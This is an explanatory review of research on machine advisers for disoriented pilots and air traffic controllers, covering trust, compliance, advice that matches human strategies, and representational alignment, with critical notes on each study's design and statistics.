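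A model that accurately predicts what a disoriented person will do may not give them good advice. In earlier work that Mannan describes, a model predicted whether a person in the MARS device would push left, push right or barely move 0.4 seconds later. It was right 87% of the time for Good balancers, 78% for Medium and 69% for Bad. In some of the cases it got wrong, the person was drifting towards a crash without correcting, and the action the model predicted was the better one. The test recordings came from the same 12 people as the training recordings, so the percentages do not measure how well the model would predict someone new.

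### Turning disagreements into training data

In *Embodying Human-Like Modes of Balance Control Through Human-In-the-Loop Dyadic Learning*, Mannan, Vimal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could correct such models. They trained one model on recordings of the Good group, one on the Bad group and one on people of all proficiencies. Nine new people then took part, starting with three 30-second trials alone.

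Next, each model controlled the pendulum while the person watched the dots and moved the joystick in the direction they thought was right. Whenever the model and the person chose different directions, the software saved the episode and reversed the direction in the matching training sample. For example, if the model pushed left with a strength of 0.6 and the person pushed right, the corrected sample was a rightward push with a strength of 0.6. The researchers added these samples to the original data and retrained the model.

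This resembles the labelling step in DAgger and shares its weakness, because the person has to steer something that does not respond. Here the person also could not see the angle, but the software treated them as right in every disagreement, including any in which they were pushing the pendulum further over.

| Model | Performance before retraining | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Close to that of skilled people | Very little; sometimes more crashes or destabilising pushes |
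| Bad | Close to that of unskilled people | Very little; no measure improved by as much as 10% |
| All-proficiency | Never crashed | Clear improvement, mainly lower speed and less swinging |

Mannan and colleagues argue that a disoriented pilot should stay in control, even if a machine that never crashes could take over, because some decisions, such as how to deal with other vehicles, still need human judgement. They therefore also tested the Good model as an adviser. When it predicted that the person was in danger of crashing, a red arrow appeared on the side the person should push towards.

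People crashed less, made fewer destabilising pushes and moved more slowly with the original Good model's advice than they had alone. Most of these measures improved a little further with the retrained model's advice, and people's average performance came very close to that of the Good model balancing alone.

Oddly, the retrained model gave slightly better advice even though it was hardly any better at balancing. Its advice may have become easier to follow, but the difference could also be chance. The researchers call the results preliminary and give averages for nine people without significance tests. The solo trials also came first, so practice may have contributed, although people usually learn little in this task.

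### Two proposed conditions

The researchers concluded that this kind of mutual training has potential only if the model is already competent and has learned from a wide variety of human behaviour, including poor behaviour. They support the need for competence by comparing the Good model's improvement with the Bad model's. But the Good model barely improved, and it got worse on some important measures, so competence was not enough.

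The All-proficiency model met both conditions and was the only one to improve substantially, which fits the proposal. But it also had the most varied training data and was the best balancer at the start, and either property alone could be a simpler explanation for its improvement. Separating these explanations would require a model that had learned from varied data but still balanced badly, and the study did not include one.

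Variety may help because a model that has learned only from skilled people has few examples of large leans, so corrections in those situations are based on little data. Poor balancers supply many such examples, although they often respond to them badly. However, the All-proficiency model also used recordings of more people, and the researchers did not test whether the variety or the quantity of data made the difference.

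### Choosing advisers with simulated pilots

For the second study, Mannan and colleagues first tried 26 possible assistants on simulated pilots. The pilots were six networks that imitated Good, Medium and Bad balancers, three trained on MARS recordings and three on recordings of the screen task. Each pilot accepted a suggestion with 80% probability and carried it out about 0.4 seconds later, with a small random error.

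An assistant gave advice when the pendulum was more than 15° from upright, or more than 12° if a separate network estimated the chance of a crash at above 80%. The researchers chose five assistants that had significantly improved at least one measure. Three were trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator. SAC and DDPG, named after standard algorithms, used the hand-written reward, while SAC-AIRL used inverse reinforcement learning to infer its reward from four skilled people. The other two, MLP and LSTM, were networks that copied human movements.

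The table shows the total number of crashes for all six simulated pilots over three 30-second trials each. Without help, they crashed 123 times. The last column shows the average number of episodes in the later sessions with people in which a person and the assistant pushed in opposite directions.

| Assistant | Learned from | Simulated pilots' crashes | Disagreements with people |
|---|---|---|---|
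| SAC-AIRL | Simulator practice, with a reward inferred from skilled people | 37 | 59 |
| SAC | Physics | 48 | 69 |
| DDPG | Physics | 55 | 132 |
| MLP | People of all proficiencies | 91 | 28 |
| LSTM | Skilled people | 125 | 28 |

The assistants that disagreed most with people also prevented the most crashes in simulation. The best of them, SAC-AIRL, learned from both physics and human data, so the results do not simply favour physics. The disagreement counts varied widely, and DDPG's standard deviation of 164 was larger than its average. All three reinforcement learners could balance alone without crashing, so many of the disagreements may have come from mistakes by people who could not see the angle.

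A model's skill at balancing did not predict how well it advised pilots. Mannan reports that the steadiest of the 26 models never crashed when balancing alone and moved at an average of only 0.3° per second. As an assistant, it reduced the simulated pilots' crashes from 123 to 95, preventing far fewer than SAC-AIRL did. Because it balanced so steadily, it may have learned little about helping a pilot recover.

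### Trust, compliance and performance

The researchers then recruited 20 people for two sessions about a week apart. In the first session, each person balanced alone, then with arrows from one of the five assistants, and then corrected that assistant while it controlled the pendulum. Four people worked with each assistant. The researchers retrained each assistant on its disagreements. In the second session, each person balanced alone, then with an original assistant of a different type, and finally with the retrained version of that assistant. Nobody knew which version was which.

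In the first session, the three reinforcement learners reduced crashes more than the two copying networks did. After retraining, this advantage often disappeared or reversed. The retrained copying networks were on average better at reducing speed and swinging. DDPG tended to make people move faster, even more so after retraining. SAC-AIRL often reduced both crashes and swinging, particularly after retraining.

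These comparisons are less reliable than they seem because Mannan and colleagues report no significance tests for them. To check for practice effects, they tested a combined score based on crashes, distance from upright and other measures. The score did not differ significantly between the two sets of solo trials, or between solo trials and trials with an original assistant in the second session. The researchers interpreted both results as evidence that people were not learning the task. But the comparison with assisted trials is also a test of whether the assistants helped, and it showed no clear overall benefit. Good assistants may have cancelled out bad ones, or a real benefit may have been too small to detect with 20 people.

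The researchers found overall that the reinforcement learners helped more but were trusted less. This fits the original assistants better than the retrained ones. In the second session, one of the 12 people who used an original reinforcement learner reported high trust, compared with four of the eight who used an original copying network. For the retrained versions, the figures were three of 12 and three of eight.

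| Assistant | Followed, original | Followed, retrained | High trust, original | High trust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-AIRL | 44% | 56% | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| SAC | 43% | 37% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| DDPG | 50% | 51% | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| MLP | 35% | 23% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| LSTM | 44% | 30% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 43% | 40% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

When asked to choose between the two versions they had just used, 70% of people preferred the retrained one, 15% the original and 15% neither. Yet people followed the retrained versions of three of the five assistants less often than the originals. They said they trusted the retrained LSTM as much as the original, but followed it far less. With four people per assistant, one person's answer changes a trust score by 25 percentage points, so the results for individual assistants are only suggestive.

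The fixed order is a more serious problem for the 70% figure. People always used the retrained assistant last, right after three trials with the original version, so they may have preferred it because they had got used to the arrows. A split of fourteen people to three is unlikely to be chance, but the study cannot separate the effect of retraining from the effect of coming second. Giving half of the people the retrained version first would have helped separate the two.

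#### Estimating compliance

The researchers could not directly observe whether a person was following an arrow, so they counted a suggestion as followed if the person pushed in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds. Someone who ignored the arrows would often do this anyway, because there were only two directions and the arrows were meant to help stop the same fall the person was trying to stop. An assistant that makes long pushes may also keep its arrow pointing the same way for longer, which makes a match more likely. This could partly explain why DDPG had the highest average compliance, 53%, despite having the most disagreements.

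The overall figure of 44% across both sessions may also need reinterpreting. The researchers present it as the share of time that people followed the advice, and contrast it with about 80% in studies of other tasks. But Mannan describes the underlying numbers as shares of the whole trial, and the assistants gave advice during only about 72% of it. If that description is correct, people followed the advice about 61% of the time it was given. The rate would still fall after retraining, from 59% to 53% in the second session.

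Both figures are lower than the 80% the simulated pilots used. An assistant chosen because it works well when people usually follow its suggestions may do worse when they often ignore them. If a person acts on only some of the suggestions, two sensible strategies can combine badly. For example, the person may accept a long push to the left and then add their own tap just as the pendulum reaches upright.

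### From balancing to flying

Mannan later tested machine advice in a flight simulator with 26 people. They steered a plane through markers in a set order, controlling its pitch and roll while its speed stayed fixed. They had a full view of the scene, so they could see their position, which the dots had hidden.

The study compared two kinds of help. An arrow pointed towards the next marker but did not show how to fly there. A "ghost plane" showed the manoeuvres a reinforcement learner would make. In the first session, people flew without help, with the arrow, and with the ghost plane. Mannan then retrained the learner behind the ghost plane on recordings of successful human flights. In the second session, 7 to 10 days later, people flew without help and with two versions of the retrained ghost plane, one that was always visible and one that appeared only when software predicted a crash or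 the next marker had been out of view for more than 30 seconds.

Mannan varied the order of the two kinds of help within each session, which removed one weakness of the earlier study, but the original ghost plane still always came a week before the retrained one. People rated their trust from 1 to 7, and the effect on their performance on a scale where 4 meant no effect.

| Help | Trust | Perceived effect | Markers reached, compared with flying alone |
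|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | More |
| Original ghost plane | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane, always visible | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change |
| Retrained ghost plane, only when needed | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change |

This time, trust in the ghost plane did not rise after retraining. It fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be because retraining had not made the machine fly more like a person. Mannan scored how far each model's flying was from that of the best human flyers, using measures such as sharp turns and repeated reversals of the stick. The retrained version that people used was further away, at 11.56, than the original learner, at 10.62.

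Mannan takes this as support for a link between human-like behaviour and trust, but the support is weak because it rests on a small change between two versions of one assistant. The arrow is evidence that people don't need a machine to share their strategy. It had no flying strategy, yet people trusted it much more than the ghost plane and reached more markers with it. They said the arrow was easier to understand, while they found it hard to stay lined up with the ghost. People in the balancing study may also have trusted the copying networks because their advice was easier to use, and similarity may be only one way to make advice easier to use.

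The retraining results are also relevant to the two proposed conditions. Mannan made seven retrained versions of the learner, and only one flew more like the best people, with a score of 10.24. In a five-minute test, it completed the course twice, while the original and the version that people used each completed it seven times. The one version that also learned from crashes and unfinished flights, and so saw the widest range of human behaviour, did not reach a single marker. It still earned the highest reward, because the simulator rewarded getting close to markers even if the plane never reached them.

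This does not refute the earlier claim that variety helps, because the two studies used different training methods. In the balancing study, a network learned what people do in many situations from recordings of poor performance, and human corrections then changed some of its actions. In the flight study, the learner inferred a reward from whole flights and treated even the failed ones as examples to imitate. Recordings of poor performance can be useful for showing the trouble people get into, but they are a bad basis for inferring goals.

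The gap between preference and performance recurred. About 84% of people preferred the ghost plane that appeared only when needed, and they trusted it significantly more than the one that was always visible. They described constant help as distracting and said occasional help left them more in control. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in crashes or markers reached.

Mannan also sorted people into 10 novices, 12 intermediates and four experts, based on how well they had flown alone. The ghost plane helped the intermediates most. The experts tended to reach fewer markers with it and spent more time upside down, yet they trusted its help more than the other groups did and believed it had improved their flying. Four people are too few to establish a pattern among experts, but a designer who looked only at their ratings would not have known that the help was making them worse.

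## Advice that matches the air traffic controller's own solution

An air traffic controller manages a block of airspace called a sector. At cruising altitude, the controller usually has to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. There are often a dozen ways to separate two aircraft, so a computer's advice can be safe and still differ from what the controller had in mind.

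### Several safe answers

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying north, at the same height and speed, and each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross. If nobody acts, they will collide. If the controller turns one of them by an angle φ when both are a distance *D* from the crossing point, the closest they will come is

√2 × *D* × sin(φ/2)

An 11° turn at 40 miles leaves a gap of 5.4 miles. A controller who waits until 20 miles needs a 22° turn for the same gap, while a 22° turn at 40 miles leaves 10.8 miles. Turning A right takes it behind B, and turning it left takes it in front, with the same gap. The controller could also turn B, turn both a little, or change either aircraft's speed or height.

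Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, uses a similar example to explain why controllers and computers disagree. Under international right-of-way rules, A should give way because B is on its right. Many controllers turn one aircraft behind the other, regardless of which has right of way, because then they don't need to keep watching the pair. Others turn both slightly so the flights share the detour. A computer that minimises distance or fuel may choose none of these.

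Strategic conformance, the match in both solution and reasoning, is hard for a controller to judge. A controller may turn aircraft A behind aircraft B to save attention, while a computer chooses the same turn to save fuel. Their solutions will differ when the shortest route passes in front of B. The controller sees only the computer's solutions and has to guess its reasoning from them, so Westin defines conformance by the computer's *apparent* way of solving problems.

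Westin expects controllers to accept advice more readily when it matches their own solutions, particularly when a system is new, but doesn't claim that such advice is better. Tailoring advice to each controller requires that each one solve similar conflicts consistently. Controllers must also differ from one another, since otherwise one system would suit them all.

### Replaying controllers' decisions

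To test the idea, researchers needed advice that was certain to match a particular controller's solution, which no software could guarantee. In the MUFASA project, they instead replayed the controllers' own decisions as advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports the main results, and Westin's thesis describes the method in full.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Each simulation contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the exit points, so controllers met the same conflict four times without noticing.

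About two weeks later, the controllers worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions replayed the controller's own solutions. The other half were a colleague's solutions, which were also safe but used a different aircraft, direction or type of instruction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and they later said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

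| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standardised rating) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. But traffic had almost the same effect on acceptance as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. The researchers suspect that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice. An 18 percentage point rise in acceptance can therefore mean that the advice suits people better or that they have less time to question it.

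The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of matching. Westin notes that the layout of the planned conflicts made some solutions look better than others, for instance because they needed a shorter detour. Most controllers would tend to choose those solutions themselves, so advice designed to differ from their choice would more often be worse, and some of the gap could reflect that difference in quality.

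### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25%. One explanation is that they did not always solve the same conflict in the same way, but this would have to happen often to account for all the rejections. If controllers accepted every replay that still matched their preference and 56.6% of the rest, as they did with a colleague's solutions, about 58% of the replays would have to no longer match their preference.

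In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this explanation and two others: a bias against machines and the design of the display. They recruited five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees. Each solved a right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between. Their consistency depended on what counted as the same solution.

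| Consistent choice | Controllers, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Acting on the same single aircraft | 6 |
| Turning an aircraft in the same direction | 8 |
| Turning the same aircraft to the right | 3 |
| Turning both aircraft | 4 |
| Sending the same aircraft behind the other | 8 |
| Sending whichever aircraft they turned first behind the other, or always in front | 11 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. The three controllers who did not qualify had split their choices two and two, so three matching choices out of four seem to have been enough to qualify. Someone choosing by coin toss would reach that 62.5% of the time, so about nine people out of 14 would qualify by chance. Ten of the controllers made the same choice all four times on at least one measure, which is better evidence. Coin tosses would produce that result only one time in eight on any single two-way measure, though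 more often across several measures.

Controllers therefore seem to be more consistent in their general plan than in its details. A replay could keep a controller's preferred order, with A passing behind B, but turn the aircraft that the controller would now leave alone. This makes it plausible that mismatches were frequent in the first experiment, but the follow-up did not show that they caused the rejections.

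The test for bias against machines was inconclusive. The five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a controller or a computer, and they accepted 19 of 20 suggestions. With so few rejections, the test could not show whether the label or a match with the controller's own solution affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice labelled as human slightly safer and more like their own. Two controllers said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, whereas people in the pendulum experiments often ignored help from assistants they said they preferred.

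The trainees tested two versions of a display that marks which headings would lead to a conflict. One version covered only the aircraft's current speed, and the other covered all its possible speeds. Trainees found the second version more cluttered but easier to understand. They accepted 72% of the advice with each version.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions (77.8%) and 12 of 18 non-matching ones (66.7%). Westin and colleagues regard this as a smaller version of the original effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. The matching advice was also an average of each trainee's earlier solutions instead of an exact replay, so it may have matched less closely.

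The researchers nevertheless proposed a way to use conformance when introducing a new system. The computer would start with solutions close to the controller's own, then move towards better ones as trust grew. This plan assumes that the computer's unfamiliar solutions are better. A later section discusses the possible gains from such disagreement.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

A working adviser has to predict how a controller would solve a conflict before the controller has solved it. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the MAHALO project's attempt to build one. Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of them because the data for the other two were faulty.

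Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, six times each. Four to six weeks later, they returned to two of these scenarios and received three kinds of advice:

- **Personal** advice followed the patterns in that controller's own solutions.
- **Group** advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian sessions and 1,296 for the Swedish ones.
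- **Optimised** advice came from a reinforcement learner that used no human solutions. Its objective was to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Controllers could accept the advice, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height. In Sweden, they could also reject the advice outright. If only matching mattered, personal advice should have done best everywhere.

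| Site and angle between the aircraft | Gap that the optimised advice aimed for | Advice with the higher agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

One reason for the reversals is that controllers at the two sites were judging different "optimised" advice. The researchers had given the learner different options for timing and separation at each site. In Italy, 20 seconds into the scenario, it recommended turns of about 15°, with a narrower gap than most controllers chose. In Sweden, it waited more than a minute and a half and aimed for a wide gap.

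The personal models were also unreliable. The neural network could not learn well from one person's data, so the researchers looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and wrote the personal advice from those. Each pattern was based on six attempts at the same conflict. A few controllers did the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the pair.

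Six examples are too few to identify such a controller's preferences reliably. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A 60% of the time and aircraft B 40% of the time. Over six attempts, the controller has a 54% chance of turning A more often, a 28% chance of turning each equally often, and an 18% chance of turning B more often. The researchers would therefore find no preference or the wrong one nearly half the time. They would have the same problem identifying the controller's preferred direction and timing.

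The controllers' ratings suggest that some of the personal advice did not match their own solutions well. In the Italian 68° scenario, when they saw only the suggested heading, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. This scenario therefore provides little evidence about whether people prefer advice that matches. In all three scenarios with a clear preference, controllers agreed more with the advice they considered more similar. But they rated agreement and similarity moments apart, just after responding, and may have called advice similar because they liked it.

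### When explanation lowers acceptance

The controllers' behaviour in the first session provides a more independent measure of similarity. For each scenario, Westin and colleagues divided controllers into two equal groups by how close their usual gap was to the gap the optimised advice aimed for. This grouping also helped to account for a surprising result about explanation.

The system presented its advice in three ways. The simplest showed a line for the suggested heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added text stating the intended gap. More explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance, which tended to fall, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

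A controller who normally leaves 6 miles between aircraft sees a line pointing 20° to the right, finds it reasonable and accepts it. If text also shows that the turn will leave 10.5 miles, the controller can see that it sends the aircraft further out of its way than necessary and reduces the turn. The same text reassures a controller who normally leaves 10 miles.

The results broadly fit this account. With the full explanation in the Italian 134° scenario, the half of the controllers whose preferences were closer to the advice changed the gap by a median of zero miles, while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Swedish version, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. More explanation generally left the first half at least as positive as before and made the second half less positive.

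These groups contained only seven or nine people. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four scenarios allow 84 tests, of which about four would reach statistical significance by chance. Eleven reached it, but one of those was in the opposite direction. In the Italian 68° scenario, with only the heading line, the controllers with more distant preferences agreed more. The account is plausible, but it needs a study designed to test it.

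### Whether acceptance is the right goal

If an explanation reveals a good reason to reject advice, it should lower acceptance. Suppose 80 of 100 suggestions are good and 20 are poor, and controllers accept 80% of each kind. They accept 80 suggestions and make the right decision 68 times. With explanations, they accept 85% of the good suggestions and 25% of the poor ones. Acceptance falls from 80 to 73, but right decisions rise from 68 to 83.

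Westin and colleagues similarly conclude from MAHALO that an explanation should help the controller decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if the controller then rejects it. It is hard to decide which suggestions are poor. A gap of 10.5 miles, for example, is safe, but whether it is excessive depends partly on the controller. Researchers would need measures that do not depend on the controller's taste, such as extra distance flown, later workload and how often the aircraft needed another instruction.

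Further experiments would need to include some bad advice. In MUFASA, the researchers told controllers that every suggestion would solve the conflict, so a wrong decision had few consequences. The experiment could not show whether people become slower to notice a dangerous suggestion once they are used to advice that resembles their own thinking. Westin warns that people can come to trust personalised systems regardless of how well the systems perform. Advice that copies a controller's habits will also copy any bad ones, which the controller will find hard to spot.

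Controllers want to know when to refuse advice. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) reports on interviews with British controllers about this. One recalled that the automatic alerts that warn of an approaching conflict made him or her nervous at first, but that he or she learned to rely on them and to recognise the few situations in which they were wrong. Controllers worried that they could not learn when an AI adviser was wrong if they could not see how it worked.

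One proposal from that work is that the adviser should always show which aircraft it has taken into account, and why. If an aircraft is missing from the list, any controller has a reason to reject the advice, whereas the intended gap of 10.5 miles in the MAHALO text is a reason only for controllers who prefer a smaller gap.

### Judging machines as trainees

The interviews were part of Project Bluebird, in which the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI controllers. The project measures similarity to a professional standard instead of to an individual's preferences. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* how they adapted NATS's basic course for new trainees.

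The AI controllers practise on about 30 exercises in a simulated sector, then take three unseen half-hour tests. Instructors watch each test and write a report on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. An assessor then grades each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a candidate passes only if every area is satisfactory. The researchers left out radio communication and human qualities such as attitude to training.

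To check that instructors could judge machines fairly, the researchers had at least seven of them score the same 19 recordings of trainees and AI controllers. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, far above what random scoring would produce but well short of full agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring machines as people.

The team tested two AI controllers, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that developers drew from expert interviews and training material. Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy a set of constraints.

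| AI controller and test date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved through human feedback, although no learning algorithm processed it. Developers read the assessor's comments and rewrote the rules so that Hawk would detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. Written comments, unlike ratings, let an assessor explain what was wrong with a plan, but a programmer has to turn them into code.

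Both systems kept aircraft far enough apart and still failed on safety, because instructors judge the method as well as the result. A climbing aircraft that should pass 6 miles from another could pass only 4 miles away if the pilot responds late or the wind changes. Trainees learn to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, so that the two remain separated even if nobody gives another instruction. An assessor noted that Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

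Here, the benefit of a human-like method goes beyond acceptance, because the taught technique protects against prediction errors. Other familiar habits may not have a similar benefit. In the first round, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to Hawk's more recognisable techniques. Falcon preferred highly optimised routes to orderly, repeatable ones. Orderly traffic is easier for a colleague to take over, but an instructor might also mark down a sound solution because it looks strange, and the grades do not separate these two reasons. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) outlines a review of another AI controller in which instructors will consider human-likeness and operational acceptability separately, which could help distinguish them.

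An AI controller can also get a poor grade because its computer is too slow. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one of the AI controllers planned so that it could keep up with the real-time test. It then struggled with long-term planning, which is partly why its strategy differed from a trained controller's.

In these tests, the AI controllers managed simulated traffic alone, so the results show whether a machine can work to a professional standard but not whether its advice would help a person already managing the sector.

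### Letting the controller choose the margin

MAHALO's researchers suggested letting controllers set some of the preferences themselves, starting with the gap between aircraft, instead of having the system learn each controller's habits from a handful of examples. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents a route planner that could allow this.

The planner extends the kind of display used in MUFASA, which shows what is possible and leaves the choice to the controller. In 2024, the Maastricht control centre introduced a display based on the same idea. The planner works out which points an aircraft can reach from its position without a conflict, too sharp a turn or too much delay. It repeats this from the most promising points until it finds a complete route. A controller could inspect each step and see which aircraft ruled out a path.

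In its basic form, the planner looks for the least delay. An extended version balances delay against separation by minimising

*w* × (delay / longest allowed delay) + (1 − *w*) × (minimum gap / actual gap)

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the longest allowed delay is 300 seconds and the minimum gap is 5 miles. One route costs 30 seconds and leaves 5 miles, and another costs 90 seconds and leaves 10 miles. With *w* = 0.9, the scores are 0.19 and 0.32, so the planner chooses the quicker route. With *w* = 0.5, they are 0.55 and 0.40, so it chooses the wider one. The choice changes at about *w* = 0.71.

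Two controllers who prefer different margins could therefore use the same planner with different settings, without supplying any examples. However, the setting covers only the margin, not whether a controller prefers to turn one aircraft or both, or to act early or late.

Planning needs to be fast for controllers to try several settings before choosing one. In simulations with 20 aircraft at the same height, the fastest version of the basic planner averaged 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a conflict-free route for 99% of them. The researchers had aimed for under 100 milliseconds so that a response would feel immediate.

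Zou and colleagues call the planner "human-centred" because of how they designed it, but they have not yet tested it with controllers. A study would need to test whether people understand the routes better when they can trace each step. It would also need to test whether they choose sensible margins in heavy traffic, when MUFASA's controllers were most inclined to accept whatever the computer suggested.

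## When similarity helps and when difference helps

Air traffic controllers accepted more advice when it matched their own solutions, but advice that always matches a person's solution cannot correct that person's mistakes. How closely a machine's strategy should match a person's therefore depends on the machine's job. A machine that teaches people, advises them or acts as a teammate whose moves they have to anticipate usually works better if it approaches the task much as they do. A machine meant to catch errors is useful only when it correctly handles cases that the person gets wrong.

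An adviser doesn't need to be similar in every respect. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people make more use of an adviser whose expertise fills gaps in their own, although they don't always trust it more.

### Measuring representational alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which two agents judge the same things to be similar or different. For example, someone who compares animals by shape will say a dolphin is more like a shark than a dog, but someone who compares them by biology will choose the dog. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and researchers measure how similarly the network represents two pictures by how close their lists are.

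*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) defines alignment as the share of such questions on which two agents agree. Two agents whose judgements are unrelated agree on about half the questions by chance. The number of questions grows from three for three objects to 485,100 for 100 objects, so a common shortcut is to have people rate how similar pairs of pictures are and correlate their ratings with the network's.

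### A teacher who sees things as the student does

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested whether alignment matters for teaching. Each of 480 people saw a grid of either 36 blank cells or 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by features such as neck length. Every cell belonged to a hidden category. A teaching program revealed one example from each category, and the person labelled the rest.

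The program chose the example nearest the middle of each category on its own copy of the grid. The researchers shuffled that copy to reduce alignment. They measured alignment by how far the shuffling had moved the items. After shuffling, an example from the middle of a category on the program's grid could be in a far corner of the student's grid, where it was a poor guide to the cells around it.

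Students of an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as students of a teacher with an alignment of 0.8 and a simulated error rate of 40%. All 480 people learned from error-free teachers, and the researchers simulated errors afterwards by changing the answer key. For a 40% error rate, they replaced each correct label with a wrong one 40% of the time and marked the same answers again, so a perfect student would have scored about 60%. The experiment shows that poor alignment can waste a teacher's knowledge, but it didn't test how people respond to a teacher who keeps giving them wrong labels.

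The effect was also less clear when the categories were columns of the grid instead of quarters. When the cells were blank, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which was not statistically significant given only six levels of alignment. Several people seemed to expect a different pattern and filled in the grid as if they were tiling it. A teacher and student can agree on where everything is and still make different assumptions about what a category looks like.

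Aligning with a whole class is also hard. In simulations, a teacher who chose examples to suit the students did well with one student but much worse as the class grew. Sucholutsky and colleagues then assigned simulated students to teachers based on both the teacher's accuracy and the teacher's alignment with the student. This raised average scores by no more than two percentage points compared with giving everyone the most accurate teacher, although the best students gained more.

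### Why moderate similarity can be worst

When a teacher gives one example per category, the learner is doing few-shot learning, which means learning from very few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted that a learner would do this best when its alignment with the teacher is high or low, and worst when alignment is intermediate.

Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering similarity questions, and a share ε of the answers would be the opposite in the student's view of things. This is like sending yes-or-no answers down a line that flips some of them at random. Information theory gives the useful information in each answer, in bits:

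1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Agreement between teacher and student | Useful information per answer | Answers needed for each useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them back. Software can do the same with ratings from a trainer who is always wrong.

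To test the prediction, the researchers compared 491 image-recognition networks with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks then learned to sort photographs into 100 new categories, using one to 80 examples of each. The five most human-like networks did best, followed by the five least human-like and then the five closest to average. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example.

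This result fits the theory less closely than it appears to, because the theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, whereas the researchers tested how far each network's alignment was from the average. A network with low alignment by this standard doesn't necessarily have reversed judgements, and it may learn well for some other reason. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and high few-shot performance. The relationship was also weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

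A human student could benefit from a reversed teacher only if the student knew it was reversed. People in the grid experiment couldn't find this out, and their accuracy generally fell as alignment fell. The U-shaped result therefore suggests that making a network slightly more human-like may not improve it, but the result doesn't support giving people a teacher who sees things very differently.

### Two partners who make different mistakes

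Suppose a person and a machine each answer a series of yes-or-no questions and are each right 80% of the time. If both are wrong about a question, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. The chance of this is

P(both wrong) = *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

where *e* is the error rate of each, here 0.2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

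| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Accuracy if they settle every disagreement correctly | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Accuracy if they settle three in four correctly | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| Accuracy if they settle half correctly | 80% | 80% | 80% |
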